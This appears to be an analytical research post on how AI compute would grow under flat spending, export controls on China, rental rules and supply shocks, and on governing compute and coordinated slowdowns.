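The world's stock of AI compute would keep growing even if AI capex stopped growing. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The stock tripled that year, so about 13.3 million of those were bought in 2025. Chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so the same budget would buy the equivalent of 17.3 million H100s in 2026 (13.3 million × 1.3). The stock would then be 37.3 million, or 1.9 times as large.

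| Year after spending stops growing | H100-equivalents added | Stock at end of year | Growth in stock | Growth if spending had halved instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 million | 37.3 million | 1.9× | 1.4× |
| 2 | 22.5 million | 59.9 million | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| 3 | 29.3 million | 89.2 million | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| 5 | 49.5 million | 176.7 million | 1.4× | 1.3× |

Over five years the stock would grow about ninefold, compared with more than 240-fold if it kept tripling. The calculation leaves out chips that wear out or become too inefficient to run. This omission matters little at first, because most of the stock is new and Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. The calculation also assumes that chip prices keep falling at the same rate. In a slump, Nvidia might cut its prices, which would make the stock grow faster.

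Training compute could stay on trend for a while. In the first two years of flat spending, the world's stock of AI compute would triple, while fourfold annual growth would require frontier runs to become 16 times larger. Developers would have to close the remaining gap, a factor of a little over five, by taking a larger share of the world's chips, putting more of their chips into training, or training for longer. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, so they could not close the gap through a larger share alone. If they doubled their share and devoted 2.7 times as large a fraction of it to training, they could stay on trend for two years, but they could not repeat this over the following two.

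Most analysts don't expect flat spending. In July the bank UBS predicted that the four largest hyperscalers' capex would grow 25 per cent in 2027 and only 6 per cent in 2028, according to UDN's *雲端巨擘資本支出估降溫*. But UBS's estimate for 2026, $673 billion, was well below what the companies forecast in October. By August, analysts had raised their original estimates of five hyperscalers' capex for 2027 by an average of 183 per cent. So far, analysts have underestimated AI spending much more often than they have overestimated it.

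### What slower compute growth would mean for capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how a slowdown in compute would affect what AI systems can do. It used the "time horizon" measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

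Their model has two equations. The first is

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

where *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* measures how efficiently algorithms use that compute. *F* can be any smooth function. The second describes how algorithms improve:

rate of change of *A* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*E* is the compute used for experiments, and *λ* sets how much extra experiments help. *β* sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. After a short adjustment, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

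*ε* × (growth rate of *C* + (*λ*/*β*) × growth rate of *E*)

where *ε* is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1 per cent more training compute. Both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means that *ε* was constant. If it stays constant, and training and experiments keep the same shares of compute, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

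The authors tested whether *ε* is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation, or 95 per cent after correcting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. But the gains seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models, and the authors do not consider the test decisive.

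They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 per cent success rate, it would reach that horizon seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. The authors call the scenario primarily illustrative.

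OpenAI's research and development compute had grown at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, so in this model a year of 1.9-fold compute growth would bring roughly 1.9-fold growth in the time horizon. In the flat-spending example, if a developer's research compute grew only as fast as the world's stock of compute, the time horizon's doubling time would be about 13 months in the first year and about 18 months in the second.

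These results assume that compute, rather than researchers, limits progress in algorithms. If human labour also matters, the results still hold as long as its growth slows along with that of compute. This is plausible in a financing shock, because developers would also have less money for salaries. But the model also assumes that AI systems cannot speed up software progress without more hardware. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to achieve such a speedup by using AI to build better AI. If the plan worked, a shortage of money for chips would delay capabilities much less than the model implies.

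In the same model, a developer can't avoid the slowdown by moving compute from experiments into final training runs. This would keep *C* on trend for a time, but *E* would grow more slowly, which would slow improvement in algorithms. Training compute could therefore stay on trend for a year or two after a financing shock while progress in capabilities was already slowing.

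## How policy and supply shocks would reach training compute

If investors lose confidence, chips remain available to any developer that can still pay for them. A government, however, can ban a developer from using chips, and a supplier that stops producing them cuts off the supply to every developer. How much a ban or a production halt would change the growth of training compute depends mainly on how many developers it affects.

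### Policies that reach one firm or one place

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered a single company, Anthropic, to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The order applied to finished models, so it could reduce training compute only indirectly, by cutting the revenue that pays for chips, and Anthropic's rivals could take on its customers. In the short run, the order may even have freed chips that had been serving those models.

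The August 2026 pause on grid approvals for data centres in Texas was a local shock. Such a pause affects each company in proportion to what it planned to build in the state, and it doesn't affect chips that are already running. A builder can wait, start again in another state or rent existing capacity, so the delay is at most the length of the pause or the time it takes to start again elsewhere, whichever is shorter. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* found that getting power quickly matters more to a data centre's returns than energy prices or tax incentives do, so a long pause gives builders good reason to move even if electricity costs more elsewhere.

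Suppose a developer plans to quadruple its compute in a year, with a fifth of the new capacity in Texas. If it loses all of that capacity and can't replace it, its compute grows 3.4-fold instead of fourfold, which puts it about six weeks behind schedule. The delay would be much longer if the Texas site was meant to be the developer's next big training cluster.

### The American rules on chips for China

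Export controls reach every developer in a country at once, and the American controls on China are the best-documented case. The first rule on advanced AI chips, in October 2022, restricted them based on how fast they did arithmetic and exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the chips they replaced but exchanged data more slowly, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them in a year.

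A stricter rule in October 2023 banned both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of the H200, a chip from the same period. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only about 224,000 H100s for training.

Policy changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required licences for the H20. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese buyers. A January 2026 rule capped shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. By May the department had approved 272,000 older-generation processors for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, as Eastland and Ford reported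 in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

Despite American approval, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China. Together they have roughly as much computing power as SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese processors. In November 2026 Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them and related products in one quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

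### What happened to Chinese training compute

Epoch AI compared 49 Chinese language models with 60 from elsewhere, each in the top ten by training compute for its group when it was released. Chinese training compute has grown more slowly, but the estimated difference in growth rates depends on how the trend lines are fitted.

| Fit | Chinese models | Other models | Gap that would open in five years |
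|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten, Epoch AI's preferred fit | 2.9× a year since October 2021 | 4.8× since 2018 | 12× |
| Top ten, chosen by a single statistical criterion | 3.5× since April 2021 | 4.3× since December 2019 | 2.8× |
| Largest model only, since late 2021 | 3.1× | 4.2× | 4.6× |

(The last column is a calculation from the growth rates.)

In the preferred fit, the growth of Chinese training compute changed pace in October 2021, a year before the first chip controls, so those controls can't have caused the change. They may have kept growth from recovering, though this is doubtful for the first year, when Chinese firms could still buy chips that did arithmetic at nearly full speed.

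Another possible cause is the earlier American restrictions on chipmaking equipment and on particular companies, such as Huawei, which the United States put on its list of restricted firms in 2019. Their effect on training was probably small, because few Chinese developers trained on Chinese chips. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that over 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 had used Western hardware.

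Chinese developers have much less money. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Export controls may explain part of that gap, since a company can't spend money on chips it isn't allowed to buy. China's compute is also split among dozens of developers, so each one's largest training run is smaller than the national total would allow.

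The comparison uses data up to 7 January 2025, so it can't show the effect of the later H20 restriction, H200 sales or November 2026 rules. It covers only 15 months after the strict rule of October 2023, and models released in those months may have trained on chips bought earlier. The controls probably slowed Chinese scaling by making good chips scarcer and more expensive, but nobody has isolated the size of the effect.

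Chinese developers' training compute has grown more slowly, but their models lag less in capabilities than in compute. On the preferred trend, Chinese developers in early 2025 were two years away from reaching the training compute that others already had. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

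Chinese developers had several ways around the controls. ChinaTalk estimated the compute available to them through each channel:

| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

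Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

Renting was the largest channel and, until recently, generally legal. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. Many Chinese laboratories trained in places like Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. ChinaTalk therefore seems to have been wrong to doubt that developers could use distant data centres for large training runs. Its concern was the delay in communicating with the data centres, but training is slowed by delay between the chips, not between the chips and the customer.

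On 19 November 2026 a new American rule closed much of this channel. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts the limit at roughly 750 H100s. Tencent's Japanese deal is about fifty times that limit. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, or three-quarters of the training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2. The limit therefore still allows the training of a model on the scale of Chinese models from mid-2025, but not of a much larger successor.

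Data centres that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If Chinese developers lost all their rented compute, their total compute would fall by 36 per cent, based on ChinaTalk's figures. At growth of 2.9 times a year, this would set them back about five months.

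Individual firms differ widely from the average. Moonshot rents its compute and prefers foreign providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to a year or more. If each new model were still larger than the last by the same factor, doubling the interval would cut annual growth from 2.9 times to 1.7 times. Zhipu and DeepSeek may be less exposed because they have been working with Huawei. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

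Later data will not let us separate out the rule's effect either. American developers have become better at blocking distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A source told The Business Times that this had already helped delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters that the company had planned to release in November. A late or small Chinese model in 2027 could therefore be due to lost chips, lost training data or both.

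The rule may not last in its present form. The Commerce Department previously advised that export law did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that the department is now claiming new authority. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that the rule, if it lasts, may push Chinese laboratories towards domestic chips and make their move away from Nvidia hard to reverse.

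None of this matters much for the worldwide trend in the short run. American companies trained the last three models known to have set the record for training compute. Some of the chips that Chinese customers can't rent may also go to frontier developers elsewhere.

### Suppliers that every developer shares

The controls work as well as they do because so few companies make the hardware. When the November rule came out, Nvidia changed supply across a region by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Because production is so concentrated, an accident or a war could disrupt training compute much more than any rule has so far.

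Which AI developers a supply shock would affect, and how soon, depends on the supplier. If Nvidia stopped selling chips, Google DeepMind could keep expanding with Google's TPUs, and Anthropic could rely on chips from Google and Amazon. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI would find it much harder to expand. A halt at ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, would mainly delay new factories. It would barely affect chip output at first, since chipmakers could keep using the machines they have. Every leading AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes from a few companies, including SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

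A halt at TSMC would be the most serious shock, because it makes the chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design. Even China has depended on it. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, that shell companies passed to Huawei despite the controls. Less than half of the chips that SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, made with a comparable process worked, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC.

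### If production in Taiwan stopped

Most of TSMC's leading-edge factories are in Taiwan. Suppose they had all stopped at the end of 2025, the latest date with good estimates of who had which chips. Companies had bought roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and 12 to 16 million of them were running. Operating compute would have grown by between a quarter and two-thirds over the next few months as companies installed the rest, and then almost stopped growing. In a normal year, the stock would have tripled to about 60 million.

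Existing chips would still allow larger training runs. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If it had used all of them for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the run would have come to

1.74 × 10⁶ × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is about eleven times Grok 4's training compute. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from Grok 4, it would not have reached that size until spring 2027, more than a year after the halt. But for a run that large, OpenAI would have had to stop serving users and running experiments for three months. With a quarter of its chips, its largest possible run would have used 2.7 times Grok 4's compute, and fourfold annual growth would have passed that size in spring 2026.

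Developers could therefore have stayed on trend for a few months to a little over a year, depending on how much else they were willing to give up. After that, one developer could expand only by taking chips from another or from the rest of the economy. Cloud companies that owned chips could charge far more for them, and developers with little cash would probably drop out first.

If the factories restarted at their old level of production and then grew as before, the world's stock of compute would stay behind its old path by about the length of the halt. Damaged factories or engineers who had left would make the delay longer. The number of developers would hardly matter, since all of them would be waiting for the same chips.

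### Whether governments can control concentrated compute

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites Sastry and colleagues (2024) for the argument that large training clusters are a good point at which to govern AI, because they are easy to detect and belong to a few owners. Chips are also physical objects that a government can count and a supplier can withhold, unlike data and algorithms, which people can copy.

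Concentration makes some policies much easier than others. A government can easily restrict what Nvidia sells, make the few largest cloud companies report who rents their chips, or require a licence for training runs that only a handful of developers could afford. Controlling chips after they are sold is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check where chips end up and who uses them, but provide no means of doing so. One company designs most of the restricted chips, but reporters have found more than 70 distributors selling them inside China.

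Spreading training over many sites could weaken controls further. Large clusters normally exchange data constantly, which ties a run to one place or a few well-connected ones. Newer methods reduce that communication by up to a factor of 500. The developers of INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters, trained it over the internet on several continents, synchronising its chips only once every 38 minutes. With such methods, a company could divide a large run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees a run above the legal limit. The November rule partly addresses this by adding together data centres that are linked to work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

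Distributed training is still a limited threat to controls on compute for frontier models. INTELLECT-1 was tiny by frontier standards, and models trained this way have performed worse than others of their size. Distributing a large run makes it harder to find but doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, which is why Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant.

### Proposals to slow down together

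In 2026 the letter *Pacing the Frontier* and essays by Amodei called for coordination on how fast AI advances. Because there are so few frontier developers, an agreement would need few signatures. It would also bind the runners-up, who could take the lead if only the leading company paused.

A rival may not join an agreement to slow down. Suppose all the leading developers agree to double their training compute each year instead of quadrupling it, but one company whose runs are a third as large keeps quadrupling. That company would have the largest training run after 19 months, or possibly sooner if customers, researchers and investors moved to it.

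Chinese developers would take longer to catch up. If the two trends in Epoch AI's preferred fit had continued after January 2025, Chinese developers would have been nearly three years behind in training compute by the end of 2026. Even if American companies alone had then agreed to stop all growth in their training compute, the agreement could have held for almost that long before a Chinese model overtook them. Export controls would lengthen that time, so a government that wanted its own companies to slow down would have a reason to keep the controls. But the capability gap is much smaller than the compute gap, and American companies would probably worry about being overtaken long before their rivals matched their compute.

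Governments may also refuse to take part in a slowdown. The BIS (2026) announcement of the November rule calls the United States the global leader in advanced computing and describes it as committed to promoting American technology abroad. A government with those aims may see a slowdown as giving up an advantage. Competitors that agree among themselves to limit what they build could be breaking competition law, so even developers that want to slow down together may need official permission. The June order to Anthropic suggests that the US government has the power to impose a slowdown on at least one company.
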